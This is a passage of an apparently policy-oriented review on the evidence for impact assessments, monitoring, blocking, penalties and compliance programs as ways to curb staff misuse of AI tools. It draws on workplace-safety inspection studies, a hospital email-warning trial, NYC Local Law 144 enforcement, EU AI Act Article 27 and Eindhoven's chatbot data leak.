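| What the inspector cited | Earlier injury record, compared with employers that had no such citation | Injuries after the inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Only the lack of a written program | Better | No effect |
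| A specific duty, such as training staff or investigating accidents | Worse | Down 22% |
| Failure to train staff | Worse | Down 44% |

The 22% is the average for inspections not prompted by an accident. Employers without the document had better records than those that complied, perhaps because many of them were small workplaces that ran safely without paperwork. An inspector who treated a missing document as a warning sign would therefore have focused on safer employers.

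Mendeloff and colleagues estimate that fixing the specific failures prevents about one injury a year in a workplace with 100 employees, reducing the total from roughly 3.7 to 2.7. That would be a worthwhile result, but it is less certain than the percentages make it seem. A second set of data, from workers' compensation reports, showed no effect, though many employers' reports were missing. The workplaces with specific failures also started with unusually bad records, and injury rates tend to fall after an unusually bad year even without an inspection. The 22% also covers only what happened after an inspector caught an employer neglecting part of its program, so it doesn't measure the effect of writing a plan without being inspected.

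Cal-OSHA, the state's safety agency, inspected 8,000 to 10,000 of more than 700,000 workplaces a year. Inspectors cited a specific duty in about 5% of inspections, so perhaps 400 to 500 workplaces a year received the kind of citation that seemed to reduce injuries. Even if injuries at all of them fell by a quarter, the effect would be too small to see in statewide figures.

The agency's leaders told Mendeloff and colleagues that inspectors often asked only whether the employer had a written document. Employers risked little by not having one, since the median penalty was $140 and the yearly chance of an inspection had fallen by almost half since 1991, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *RAND Finds I2P2 Works in California, When It's Enforced* (2012). Employers facing their first inspection were no more likely to have a written program two decades after the rule began than in its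 early years. After inspectors cited an employer, however, they were much less likely to find another violation of the rule there. Mendeloff called the safety effects "real, but not very large", and thought the main reason they weren't larger was that inspectors often checked only for the document.

*The Pennsylvania Certified Safety Committee Program* (Liu, Burns and colleagues, 2008) found a similar split. Injury rates at firms that joined a state program for workplace safety committees did not fall more than at other firms. But among the firms that joined, rates fell further at those that complied well with its requirements than at those that complied poorly. Some of that difference is probably a selection effect.

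A data protection authority that closes a case once the deployer sends a copy of its impact assessment is repeating what the California inspectors did. Mendeloff and colleagues suggest that inspectors should still look for actual hazards and, when they find one, ask the manager how the program allowed it. British inspectors do something similar with employers' compulsory risk assessments. In a case like Evansville's, a regulator taking this approach would ask the chief where the assessment had considered personal searches, which safeguard the department chose, and why it failed to stop this officer.

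### How many organizations complete and publish them

New York City offers the best-documented test of whether organizations do the required analysis at all. Its Local Law 144 covers software that scores or screens people for jobs and promotions. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* explains that employers using such software must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year, publish the results and tell candidates about the tool. The audit looks for bias in the software, not misuse by recruiters, but the duty resembles an impact assessment in that the employer must commission the analysis and disclose it.

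The State Comptroller, New York State's chief auditor, examined how the city had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. In an audit published in December 2025, the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticized the handling of complaints and the accuracy of compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city had found one case of non-compliance among a group of 32 companies, while the state's auditors found 17 potential cases in the same group, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a secondary account.

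If all 17 potential violations were real, the city had detected only about 6% of them. The 17 can't be converted into a share of the 32 companies, because one company can break the law in several ways. The number also doesn't give a citywide audit completion rate, because the law covers only tools that carry substantial weight in a hiring decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. A company with no audit on its website may be breaking the law, or it may not use a tool the law covers.

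The city had particular trouble finding violations when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to the Comptroller's statement, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted. An employer that posted a flawed audit was therefore more likely to attract attention than one that ignored the law completely. Job applicants, who might have complained, often did not know that a tool had screened them.

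Other schemes also lack the denominator needed to calculate a completion rate. Canadian departments must publish their algorithmic assessments, so anyone can count them, but calculating the rate also requires a full list of the systems that needed assessing. Data protection impact assessments are harder to count. EU and UK law require organizations to complete one before handling personal data in a way that is likely to put people at high risk, but do not require them to publish it. A regulator usually sees an assessment only if it asks for it, or if the organization consults the regulator because a high risk remains.

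Even if every organization completed its impact assessments, that would not show that the assessments reduced harm. The Comptroller's auditors examined enforcement, and FRA interviewed people about how they assess risk. Neither design can show whether organizations that complete an assessment later have fewer violations than similar organizations that don't. The pollution and injury studies are more informative on that question, even though they concern chemicals and machinery.

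### Article 27 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires some deployers to carry out a version of the impact assessment, separately from their other duties under the Act. *Article 27* applies to high-risk systems on a list of sensitive uses that includes hiring, policing and access to public benefits, but exempts systems for running critical infrastructure. It binds public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and firms that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance.

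Before first using the system, the deployer must set out:

- the processes in which it will use the system, in line with the system's intended purpose;
- how long and how often it will use it;
- which groups of people the use is likely to affect;
- the specific risks of harm to them;
- how people will oversee the system;
- what it will do if the harm occurs, including its internal governance and complaint procedures.

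The deployer then sends the results to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for AI systems, using a standard questionnaire. The deployer must update any information that it believes has changed.

Article 27 would require a European police force that bought a face-search service to do all this. It would not require it of a law firm that drafts motions with a chatbot, and probably not of a hospital whose doctors paste notes into one, because general-purpose chatbots used in this way are not on the list. Article 27 therefore does not cover two of the most ordinary forms of AI misuse.

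Even for the police force, the duty is weaker than the six steps. The deployer doesn't have to consider dropping the system, and the authority doesn't have to approve the assessment before use begins. The description of processes covers only use for the intended purpose, which excludes an officer searching for a neighbor. A conscientious writer would include such misuse under the risks of harm, but someone in a hurry could fill in every box without it. In similar cases, the deployer may also rely on an earlier assessment or on one by the system's provider. A provider knows how often its software makes false matches, but not whether this force's supervisors check the searches.

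The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed the application of Article 27 to the listed uses from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. Its preamble attributes the postponement to delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities. As of December 2026, no deployer has to complete an Article 27 assessment, and any that promises one is volunteering to meet the duty early.

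The same regulation changed how the assessment relates to the data protection version. The older wording, on the European Commission's *Article 27* page, required the new assessment to complement an existing data protection assessment. Deployers may now insert parts of the data protection assessment or refer to them. EDRi, a network of digital-rights campaigners, warns in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that this shortcut could narrow the exercise to data protection. Formally, the shortcut applies only where the data protection assessment already meets one of the new duties. Whether deployers use it more broadly will depend partly on the questionnaire's wording, and the European Commission was still preparing a template in November 2025.

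Article 27 will apply to a system on the market before December 2, 2027 only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless. A bank could therefore use an older credit-scoring system for years without writing an assessment, while a rival that buys a new system must write one. Comparing complaints and violations at the two kinds of bank would give researchers a rare chance to measure what the assessment achieves. The comparison would work only if banks don't rush to buy before the deadline to avoid the paperwork, because those that do might well be less careful.

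## Monitoring, technical controls and penalties

An impact assessment prevents misuse only if the organization then changes something, and the useful change is often a limit on a tool or a check on how staff use it. Rules and courses try to change what employees know and want, then rely on them to remember it with a deadline approaching. Limits and checks change what employees can do, how likely misuse is to be noticed, or what happens afterwards. They can therefore influence people who know the rule and don't care about it, such as the Evansville officer who disguised personal face searches.

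### Seven measures and what each one leaves open

Suppose that a city's social services department worries about caseworkers putting clients' files into a public chatbot. "Monitoring" and "safeguards" could mean any of seven things:

| Measure | What the department does | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking | Makes public chatbots unreachable from work computers | Private phones and home computers |
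| Approved tool | Gives caseworkers a chatbot under a contract that protects the data | Staff who prefer another chatbot |
| Logging | Records who used which tool, when and for what | Everything, until somebody reads the log |
| Sampling | Has a supervisor read a random selection of logged uses | Rare misuse, and misuse that looks legitimate |
| Prompt notice | Writes to an employee within a day of an apparent breach | The first breach, and any that nobody detects |
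| Check before release | Holds a letter until a person or program has verified it | Data that the caseworker has already uploaded |
| Discipline | Suspends or dismisses people who break the rule | Anyone who expects to get away with it |

Blocking AI tools and providing an approved one affect the opportunity for misuse. Sampling and prompt notice affect the chance of being noticed, and discipline affects the consequences. A check before release doesn't prevent an employee's mistake, but it stops the mistake from reaching a client or a court.

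Logging by itself changes little. The Evansville officer's searches were logged with unrelated case numbers before anyone reviewed them. Reviewing a sample makes a log useful, mostly against people who misuse a tool often. If a supervisor reads a random 5% of searches and recognizes half of the improper ones they read, an officer who makes one improper search has a 2.5% chance of being caught, and an officer who makes 40 has a chance of about 64%.

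How well a check before release works depends on who or what does it. At Sullivan & Cromwell, the firm's citation review missed the invented cases. A program that looked up every cited case, and held the document if one did not exist, would not make mistakes from fatigue. But it would pass a real case that the chatbot had misquoted, unless it also compared the quotation with the original.

### An email on the night of the breach

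Hospitals are a good place to study prompt notice because their electronic systems log who opens each patient's record. *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access to Protected Health Information* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022) examines a large academic medical center that used software to flag suspicious access. Between January and July 2018, the software flagged 444 medical staff for opening, without permission, the record of a patient they were not treating. Later checks confirmed that every case was a breach.

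The hospital emailed 219 of these employees on the night of the access. The email said the hospital had seen them open a patient's record without any work reason that it knew of, and that doing so without authority violates privacy. The other 225 received no email. By the end of July, 4 of the warned employees (2%) had improperly opened a record again, compared with 90 of the unwarned employees (40%). Those 90 committed 326 further breaches, an average of 3.6 each.

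The hospital disciplined nobody until the trial was over, so the drop did not depend on actual punishment. The recipients may still have expected punishment, since the email told them that their employer had identified them. It also told or reminded them that they had broken a rule. The center forbids staff to open the records of relatives, friends and coworkers without written authorization, and some may have thought that doing so was harmless. Of the 326 repeat breaches, 313 involved the same patient as the first, which looks more like interest in a particular person than a habit of browsing. The trial can't separate the effect of the information from the effect of being noticed. The Zurich phishing experiment, in which a warning email copied to the manager reduced repeat failures, can't separate them either.

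More than a quarter of the repeat breaches by unwarned staff came within ten days of the person's first breach. A warning sent with a quarterly audit would have come too late to prevent these, although the hospital did not test slower warnings.

The direction of this result is more reliable than its exact size. The title calls the trial nonrandomized, but the text describes the warned employees as "randomly selected" without explaining how. The statistical methods paragraph describes a comparison of Medicaid costs at nonprofit and for-profit hospitals, which evidently belongs to another paper. Culbertson worked for Protenus, which sells software for monitoring access to patient records. Still, only a very lopsided selection could have produced a gap between 2% and 40% if the warnings had no effect.

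The trial also measured only what the software could detect. An employee who had received the email could have asked a colleague on the patient's treatment team to look, and the software would have recorded legitimate access. All 444 employees had already committed a breach, so the email could prevent only repeat breaches.

An employer could copy this design for an approved chatbot by having a program scan uploads for clients' names and message the employee the same evening. The effect would probably be smaller, because a caseworker who stops uploading files has to write the summaries by hand, while a nurse who stops reading a neighbor's record loses nothing at work.

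### Random inspections in California

Outside inspectors influence staff indirectly, by putting pressure on the employer, who may then change what staff do. The RAND study of California's workplace safety rule found fewer injuries after inspectors cited employers for specific failures. However, those employers had started with unusually bad records, which tend to improve anyway. A later study largely avoided this problem because its employers were chosen at random.

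Between 1996 and 2006, Cal/OSHA randomly picked some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of them with 409 workplaces that the agency had not inspected. All were single-site firms with at least ten employees. Each comparison firm was in the same industry and region as an inspected one, and as close to it in size as possible.

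After an inspection, injuries fell by 9.4% and the cost of injury claims by 26%, relative to the comparison firms. Levine (2012) testified to a congressional subcommittee that the decline appeared to last at least five years, the longest period studied. The average firm had paid out about $25,000 a year in claims, so a 26% cut would save it roughly $6,600 a year. Inspections did not detectably reduce employment, sales or credit ratings. By 2006, 4.4% of the inspected firms had closed, compared with 5.6% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

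To avoid the detection problem, Levine and his colleagues counted workers' compensation claims rather than injuries in employers' logs. Inspectors often find that a log is incomplete and order the employer to keep a fuller one, so logged injuries can rise after a visit while real injuries fall. The researchers used claims because an inspection gives nobody a new reason to file or withhold one.

Levine went a little too far in telling the subcommittee that the study had the strength of a clinical trial, because the comparison group was not random, although the inspections were. The US Department of Labor points out in its appraisal that the researchers did not have the list Cal/OSHA had drawn names from, so they had to build a comparison group from uninspected firms. Inspectors also had some discretion over whether to visit a firm on the list. The department rates the causal evidence as "moderate",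 while noting that injuries had followed similar trends in the two groups before the inspections. That rating is fair, and the study is still among the best evidence that checking on employers changes what happens to their workers.

The study probably understates the overall effect of inspection. Uninspected firms knew they might get a visit, and any extra care they took for that reason would have narrowed the gap between them and inspected firms. The study also can't show which part of an inspection reduced injuries. An inspector can expose a violation, explain a rule the employer had misunderstood, or remind managers that safety matters.

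A data protection authority could choose deployers in the same way and ask each for a random sample of its chatbot or face-search logs. Measuring the result would be harder, because an injured worker has a reason to file a claim, while a patient whose notes were entered into a chatbot usually never finds out.

### Laws, fines and inspections in 106 studies

The California result is better than the average for this kind of research. *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014), a systematic review for the Campbell Collaboration, covers 106 studies of what governments do to keep companies within the law. It includes crimes that people commit on a company's behalf but not offenses with mainly personal motives, so it applies more to a manager who tolerates uploads because they save money than to the Evansville officer.

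Simpson and colleagues reviewed studies that compared companies, individuals or whole regions. Some measured offending at one point in time, and others followed it over time. The review therefore gives a separate average for each combination instead of pooling all the results.

| Intervention | Estimates averaged | What the averages show |
|---|---|---|
| Laws | 14 | Slight deterrence at a single moment, none in the two studies over time; nothing statistically significant |
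| Punitive sanctions, such as fines or arrest | 45 | Mostly close to zero; nothing statistically significant |
| Regulatory policies, such as inspections | 51 | Some deterrence of individuals, from very few studies; contradictory results for companies |
| Several of these at once | 11 | A small deterrent effect on individuals and on companies |

Of the 25 averages, 16 pointed toward deterrence, but only four were statistically significant. Chance alone would produce about one significant result in 25, and three of the four only just passed the threshold. The two averages for combined interventions were correlations of about 0.1, so the interventions accounted for roughly 1% of the variation in offending.

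The estimates for regulatory policies contradict each other. Eight that compared groups of companies showed a large deterrent effect (d = 0.87), while 18 that correlated the amount of regulation with the amount of offending showed an effect slightly below zero. Simpson and colleagues speculate that beyond some point regulation provokes defiance. A simpler, plausible explanation is that agencies send inspectors to companies with more problems, so heavily inspected companies have more violations even if each inspection helps. Levine warned the subcommittee about this bias, which random selection avoids.

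This evidence doesn't rule out effective penalties. Most of the averages rest on fewer than ten studies, and the review describes corporate offenders as seldom facing detection and often receiving fines smaller than the harm they did. The studies may therefore mainly show how weak the usual threat is. A fine for breaking a promise to a regulator would be a similarly weak threat if nobody checked whether the organization kept it. But older studies and those with weaker designs were more likely to find an effect, which gives no reason to expect that better research would reveal strong deterrence.

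### Eindhoven's check of its uploads

Few organizations have published what their own records showed about staff use of AI. The Dutch city of Eindhoven did so after checking activity from September 23 to October 23, 2025, and found that employees had uploaded files containing personal data to public AI sites. According to a blog post by Lintermans, a letter to the city council mentioned CVs, internal reports and records under the Youth Act, the Dutch law on care for children. Most of the files came from the social services. The municipality reported a data leak to the Dutch data protection authority on October 23.

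The authority had been worried about Eindhoven for years. It warned the city in the summer of 2022, and the city responded with an improvement plan that proved inadequate. *Municipality of Eindhoven is not adequately protecting residents’ privacy*, an article in the local university's news site Cursor, reports that the city carried out privacy assessments late or not at all and did not report data breaches on time. In March 2023 the authority put the city under closer supervision. Its letter to the city, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Reactie voortgangsrapportage geïntensiveerd toezicht* (2024), lists the five indicators it followed: retention periods, impact assessments, data breaches, the role of the data protection officer, and governance. Only the data breach indicator concerns what staff do, and it depends on the city noticing a breach.

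The city also had written principles. On September 26, three days into the period it later checked, it published a privacy policy in its official gazette, the Gemeenteblad (2025). The policy said that the city "always" treats personal data with respect and care. A month is too short for a policy to change habits, so this doesn't test whether the policy worked. But anyone who judged Eindhoven by its written policies that autumn would have missed what was happening in social services.

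Afterwards the city blocked public AI sites such as ChatGPT and allowed staff to use only Microsoft's Copilot, inside its secured environment. It also tightened monitoring and asked OpenAI to delete the files. Westhoeve (2026), in *AI in the Workplace*, a law firm's commentary, attributes the uploads to ignorance and convenience, not malice. That is likely, though motives can't be established from a record of uploads.

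The check can't show how long staff had been uploading files before September 23, and Westhoeve describes the scope of the leak as unclear. The block also makes a second check of the same kind less informative. Suppose staff uploaded 200 files a month before the block, all visible to the employer, and now upload 60 from their own phones, none of them visible. Misuse has fallen by 70%, but the records show a fall of 100%. To find the true figure, the employer needs another source, such as an anonymous survey.

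Eindhoven moved its staff to Copilot, its approved tool, eight months after Amsterdam stopped a trial of it in February 2025 because of privacy risks. Amsterdam also banned generative AI for its staff in early 2025, except for approved tools, according to NL Times. *Municipalities reconsider deployment of Microsoft Copilot* (2025), from VNG, the association of Dutch municipalities, cites an assessment by the national government's software-purchasing office, which concluded that organizations could not use Copilot lawfully for the time being. Microsoft may have fixed the problems before Eindhoven's move. Even so, approving a tool means accepting its risks, and two cities can reasonably disagree about whether to do that.

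What Eindhoven's staff did is probably common, and the city stands out more because it checked. The data protection authority has warned that employees often use chatbots on their own initiative and against their employer's rules, Computable reports. It had received one report about a telecom worker who entered a file of customers' addresses into a chatbot. Uniserver's *Helft van de Gemeentemedewerkers Gebruikt AI op eigen Initiatief* (2025), a survey of IT decision-makers in Dutch municipalities, put the share of officials using AI on their own initiative at 55% and reported that only about half of the municipalities had an AI policy. These figures deserve caution because the respondents were not the people whose behavior is in question, and because Uniserver sells private cloud services. It used the results to advise municipalities to use private systems on Dutch infrastructure instead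 of other companies' AI, as NL Times (2025) reported.

### Trust, private phones and unreported mistakes

Critics argue that monitoring damages trust. Staff who feel watched may stop doing things that logs don't record, such as mentioning a colleague's worrying shortcut. *Deterrence approach on the compliance with electronic medical records privacy policy*, a survey at a medical center in Taiwan, offers some support. Among employees who perceived more computer monitoring, intention to follow the privacy policy depended less on how certain they thought punishment was. The paper recommends monitoring in the least intrusive way possible and telling staff about it.

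The finding may have an explanation other than resentment of monitoring. Another reminder that punishment is certain may have little effect on employees who already feel watched, in which case monitoring and the threat of sanctions are substitutes and don't undermine each other. The survey also measured intentions rather than conduct, in a convenience sample at one hospital. The trial of email warnings can't settle the question because it did not measure morale.

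The effects of monitoring depend heavily on what the employer records. Software that captures every keystroke exposes an employee's private messages along with any misuse, while a log inside the approved chatbot exposes only what the employee did with that tool. Gemeente Meierijstad (2025), the AI policy of another Dutch municipality, takes the narrower approach. It requires AI tools to log who used them, when and how, and requires the municipality to tell staff how it monitors them. Nobody has shown that this preserves trust, but it answers the complaint about secrecy. A caseworker who objects to any record has to explain why clients should accept having no record of how their files were used.

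Another worry is that a ban pushes use onto private devices. This does happen, as when police officers got around Clearview bans through colleagues elsewhere. *Widespread Corporate Data Leaks via ChatGPT Use by Employees* (2025), an entry in the AI incident database of the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, reports a study by LayerX Security, which sells browser-monitoring software. According to the study, 77% of employees paste sensitive company data into AI tools, often through personal accounts. That figure comes from a vendor and is probably too high for employees in general, but personal accounts are a real weakness because the employer can't see them or have their contents deleted.

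The effect of blocking depends on how many people work around it. An employee who finds ChatGPT blocked has to move the client's file onto a phone to use it anyway, which takes time and makes it hard to pretend that nothing is wrong. Most careless users will give up, especially if the approved tool is good, but determined ones will continue and be harder for the employer to see. Blocking therefore suits an organization whose problem is carelessness, as Eindhoven's seems to have been, much better than one whose problem is a group of enthusiasts. Blocking ChatGPT in some departments a few months before others would show how large the effect is, but neither Eindhoven nor Amsterdam did this.

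Penalties may also discourage reporting. A lawyer who expects to be dismissed for filing an invented citation has good reason not to report it. This risk is greatest where the employer relies on people to report misuse, and much smaller where software detects it, as at the hospital. ICML didn't rely on reports either when it rejected the papers of required reviewers whose reviews failed its hidden-text test.

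Penalties can also increase reporting if they fall on concealment. In the late 1980s the federal safety agency imposed multimillion-dollar fines on a few large plants for keeping poor injury records. Levine told the subcommittee that the injury rates reported by very large manufacturing plants then more than doubled. Presumably this was because managers recorded more injuries, not because the work had become twice as dangerous. An employer could apply the same idea to chatbots by correcting staff who admit to an upload and disciplining those who hide one.

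The hospital's result suggests that a prompt email may often be enough after a first breach, but it would not be an adequate response to some offenders. In the Dutch municipality of Brunssum, an employee in the citizen services department used the town's systems to look up personal data and pass them to criminals. The mayor described the case in *Misbruik van persoonsgegevens door gemeenteambtenaren* (2026), a publication on how municipalities can prevent and detect such abuse. National investigators established what had happened, and prosecutors charged the employee. Someone who passes personal data to criminals already knows that it is wrong, so a town has to rely on limiting which records each employee can open and on having someone check the access logs.

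## Compliance programs taken as a whole

An organization that writes rules on AI, trains its staff, reads its logs and punishes offenders has most of a compliance program. These measures may work better together than the evidence on each one suggests, because each supplies something the others lack. The obvious test is to compare how often organizations with and without full programs break the law.

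The core of a compliance program is a compliance management system, in which managers list the laws that apply to them, make somebody responsible for each one, track progress and correct failures. Firms use these systems for pollution, workplace safety, finance, health care and aviation, and some regulators require them. Coglianese and Nash (2021) reviewed the research in *Compliance Management Systems* and found that firms with certain types of system had fewer violations and managed risks better, but they call these effects "rather modest". In the later essay *Building Better Compliance*, Coglianese credits the systems with at most a small positive effect.

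Compliance programs seem to work better when outsiders check them. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008) summarizes earlier research on self-regulation, in which firms commit to policing themselves. Several studies found that self-regulation improved compliance or performance when outsiders monitored and certified the firms. Most found little connection between self-regulation and any measurable improvement, and King and Lenox linked membership in Responsible Care, the chemical industry's program, to worse performance. The difference matters for AI because a deployer can pay an auditor to certify that it meets the standard for AI management systems that ISO, the international standards body, published in 2023.

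### Surveys of firms and of their staff

Since 1991 Australia's competition regulator has encouraged, and sometimes forced, businesses to adopt programs to prevent breaches of competition and consumer law. Parker and Nielsen surveyed 999 of the country's largest businesses, by number of employees, to find out how much of a recommended program each had put into practice. Implementation was partial and often half-hearted. It may have been worse than the survey showed, since businesses have reason to present themselves well.

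The survey measured adoption rather than violations, but its result affects every study that compares firms with and without a program. If many of the firms counted as having a program have one only on paper, the comparison will show a small effect even if real programs work well.

*Toward Effective Codes* (Kaptein, 2011) related how much unethical behavior people had observed to the content of the firm's code of conduct, how often and how well the firm communicated it, and whether senior and local managers made it part of daily work. Together these factors accounted for 32% of the variation in observed misconduct. Having a code accounted for very little by itself and was counterproductive under some conditions.

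Kaptein later studied nine components of ethics programs among 5,065 employees of American companies. Employees observed less unethical behavior in organizations that had more of these components. Accountability policies, which make staff answerable for their conduct, were most strongly associated with less misconduct, while screening job applicants had no association with it. Like the evidence from the hospital that emailed staff on the night they opened a patient's record, the accountability finding suggests that people behave better when they expect to answer for what they do.

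Kaptein also worked out the best order for adopting the components, starting with a code. Although a code was found to achieve little alone, it can still come first because training and discipline both need a rule to refer to. The order deserves less confidence than the other results, because a survey taken at one moment can't show what happened as organizations added components one by one.

Employee surveys can capture violations that never reach official records, but the same person describes both the program and the misconduct. Someone who likes the firm may remember its ethics office and overlook its lapses, while someone who resents it may do the reverse. That alone could link programs to less reported misconduct, even if they changed nobody's behavior.

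A 2002 study by McKendall, DeMarr and Jones-Rikkers, which used official records, was less encouraging. It compared large firms' ethics programs with their violations of workplace-safety law and found no sign that the programs reduced violations. Toffel and Short cite this study as evidence that some firms use self-regulation to hide wrongdoing. Another possible explanation is that the programs concentrated on matters such as bribery and conflicts of interest, which would do little to get an unguarded machine fixed. By the same reasoning, a bank's excellent program against money laundering is poor evidence that its staff use chatbots properly.

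### Plants that reported their own violations

The most careful comparison of firms comes from American environmental law. Since 1995, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has reduced or waived penalties under its Audit Policy for companies that find a violation themselves, report it promptly, correct it and take steps to prevent another. The companies must also run regular internal audits, which amount to a compliance program for pollution. Nearly 3,500 facilities reported violations under the policy between 1997 and 2003.

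Toffel and Short tested whether these facilities then had fewer accidental releases of toxic chemicals, such as spills and ruptured tanks. Among plants covered by the Clean Air Act, they matched each one that had reported itself with others in the same industry that had identical records of inspections, violations and enforcement actions in each of the previous two years. The full sample contained 19,986 plants, of which 688 had reported themselves, although only some of these had to publish data on releases.

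After reporting themselves, plants had 20% fewer accidental releases than the matched plants, or about 0.35 fewer a year, where the average had been 1.7. The improvement came mainly from plants with no recent citations, where releases fell by 23%. Releases fell by 7% at plants with at least one recent citation, which chance could easily explain. The difference between the two groups is borderline, since chance would produce one that large about 6% of the time. But the pattern was similar among financial advisers when their licensing exam covered more ethics, with little or no effect on those who already had a record of misconduct.

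The published version, Toffel and Short (2011), *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, adds that self-reporting firms improved their compliance as well as their environmental performance. Its abstract reports this as a general result, without separating firms with clean records from those with poor ones. A regulator who read only the abstract might expect too much improvement from a plant with a history of violations.

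Plants report their own releases, so better internal audits may raise the number of recorded spills and hide part of a real improvement. The data could also overstate the improvement, because regulators inspected self-reporting plants 17% less often than the matched plants, and a plant that expects fewer visits may log its spills less carefully. Neither effect can be measured from these data.

Toffel and Short argue that regulators can learn something from a self-report because it is risky to make. Adopting a code of conduct is easy for both badly run and well-run firms, so a code doesn't help anyone tell them apart. Reporting a violation, by contrast, invites attention that a firm with worse things to hide would rather avoid. But firms with poor records report themselves too, so a regulator still has to read the report alongside the firm's history.

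The same two researchers also studied hundreds of industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act to learn when a promise to self-police is more than symbolic. *Virtue or Else*, in Stanford Social Innovation Review, reports that plants kept their commitments more often when regulators inspected them heavily, and less often when they had made the commitment under an explicit threat of penalties. This suggests that an organization that promises an AI program in the middle of an investigation is less likely to follow through.

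### Why the effects are small

Many firms adopt a compliance program mainly to protect themselves from the government. *Cadillac Compliance Breakdown* describes companies that believe a top-of-the-range program will help them avoid an investigation, and puts average spending by multinational corporations at about $3.5 million a year. Such a program needs the features a prosecutor will look for. These may be useful, but the firm has little reason to check whether they change what staff do.

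*The Criminalization of Compliance* (2017) recounts that an admiring article once called Intel's antitrust program a "valuable model" for any enterprise facing regulators' scrutiny. Intel taught employees the basic rules, such as not fixing prices, and then ran mock investigations in which it acted like an aggressive regulator looking for evidence of illegal conduct. New York's attorney general later said that the program had taught employees to cover up violations. That is an accuser's view, but an employee who has been through a mock investigation knows what investigators look for, and can use that knowledge to obey the law or to avoid leaving a record of breaking it.

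Martinez (2026) argues in *Purpose-Driven Compliance* that firms should not take enforcers' priorities as their own standard. For example, a hospital that follows its privacy regulator's concerns will stop doctors from pasting patient notes into a public chatbot. If it started from its own purpose of treating patients well, it would also worry about an approved chatbot inventing a symptom in a referral letter, an error that a privacy regulator may never ask about.

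Firms also tend to measure their compliance efforts rather than the results. In *How Can We Tell Whether Compliance Programs Work?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021), Benjamin van Rooij and Melissa Rorie write that companies are more likely to record accurately how many courses they offered, or how much they spent on safety equipment, than how often staff broke the law. According to Soltes (2018), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Corporate Compliance Programs*, managers who want better figures struggle to produce them, as do prosecutors who have to judge a program.

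Measuring compliance well can expose an organization to legal risk. If a law firm audits 500 AI-assisted drafts and finds 30 with unchecked citations, it learns where to improve, but it also creates a record that an opponent or regulator could use against it. Counting completed training courses doesn't create this risk. Van Rooij and Rorie therefore want regulators to reassure companies that honest measurement will not hurt them.

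Managers' incentives often conflict with the program as well. In a 2016 survey by the accounting firm EY, 42% of nearly 3,000 executives said they could justify unethical behavior to meet financial targets. They may not act on that view, but staff follow executives' example. In a social services department, the compliance office may count how many caseworkers finished the AI course, while their manager is judged on how many cases they close. A caseworker who saves an hour by uploading a case file to an AI tool helps the manager, as long as nobody discovers the upload.

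Directors could correct this, but Armour, Garrett and colleagues (2020), who examined how boards oversee compliance, treat directors' time as scarce. They looked for evidence of oversight in sources including board committee charters, which show which committee is responsible for compliance but not how much meeting time it spends on it.

### When courts accept the program as proof

A program that changes little can still help a firm in court. Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, developed this argument most fully in *Working Law* (2016), a book about American civil rights law. The statutes banned discrimination at work without specifying how employers should comply. Employers responded with measures that outsiders could see, such as an equal-opportunity policy and a complaints procedure. Personnel managers and lawyers promoted these as the way to comply, and other employers copied them.

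Judges then had to decide whether an employer had discriminated. They couldn't observe a manager's motives but could read a policy, and Edelman argues that they came to treat having one as evidence of fair treatment, so employers helped define the law meant to restrain them. Edelman and several colleagues tested the idea on 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges deferred to such policies and procedures more often over time.

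Employers' procedures may have improved over the same decades, so the trend does not prove that the judges were wrong. But Dobbin and Kalev found that harassment training for all employees did not increase the share of women in management, which suggests that judges should ask for more than a list of measures. Judges will be tempted to accept such a list in AI cases too. If a patient sues because a doctor pasted medical notes into a chatbot, the hospital's AI policy will be among the first documents its lawyers produce.

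Krawiec, whose 2003 article popularized the term "cosmetic compliance", warns about what happens after lawmakers write the rules. Rules leave gaps, and the organizations with the greatest stake in a rule's meaning fill its gaps as they put it into practice. For example, a duty to give staff "adequate" AI training could eventually come to mean whatever module most employers have bought.

Defenders of compliance programs reply that nobody counts the violations a program prevents. A bribe that a salesperson considered and dropped leaves no trace, while one that was paid can end up in the newspapers. Kaplan, in *A 30-Year Experiment in Ethics and Compliance*, says that the approach will last "not so much as a matter of proof but of logic". He quotes Joe Murphy, one of the lawyers who first proposed it, who answers the question of whether compliance works by asking, "does management work?" On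 this view, a program is what managers do when they want staff to obey the law.

At a single organization, such as Sullivan & Cromwell, outsiders see only the failures, not the violations a program prevented. Comparing many firms can reveal prevention. If programs work, firms that have them should show a lower rate of violations than firms without them, provided that violations are equally likely to come to light in both groups. Coglianese and Nash looked for this difference and found a small one.

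Murphy's question also has an answer. Bloom and colleagues (2013) gave free management advice to randomly chosen textile plants in India, and productivity rose by about 17% in the first year compared with plants that did not get the full advice. Researchers could test compliance programs the same way. Even if managers must use some program to influence staff, the usual package of code of conduct, training course and hotline may not be a good one.

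Some people who work in compliance concede that the evidence is thin. One asked in ACC Docket, a magazine for in-house lawyers, whether programs built on the official American model had reduced corporate crime, and was "hard pressed to find support" for the idea. But the corporate crime rate can't show whether the programs work. *Building Better Compliance* points out that the US government regularly surveys people about violent crime, but nobody regularly measures how often companies break the law.

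### Who adopts a program, and how that distorts the comparison

The researchers who compared firms did not assign compliance programs at random. Firms adopted programs either by choice or because a regulator required it, and each route distorts the comparison differently.

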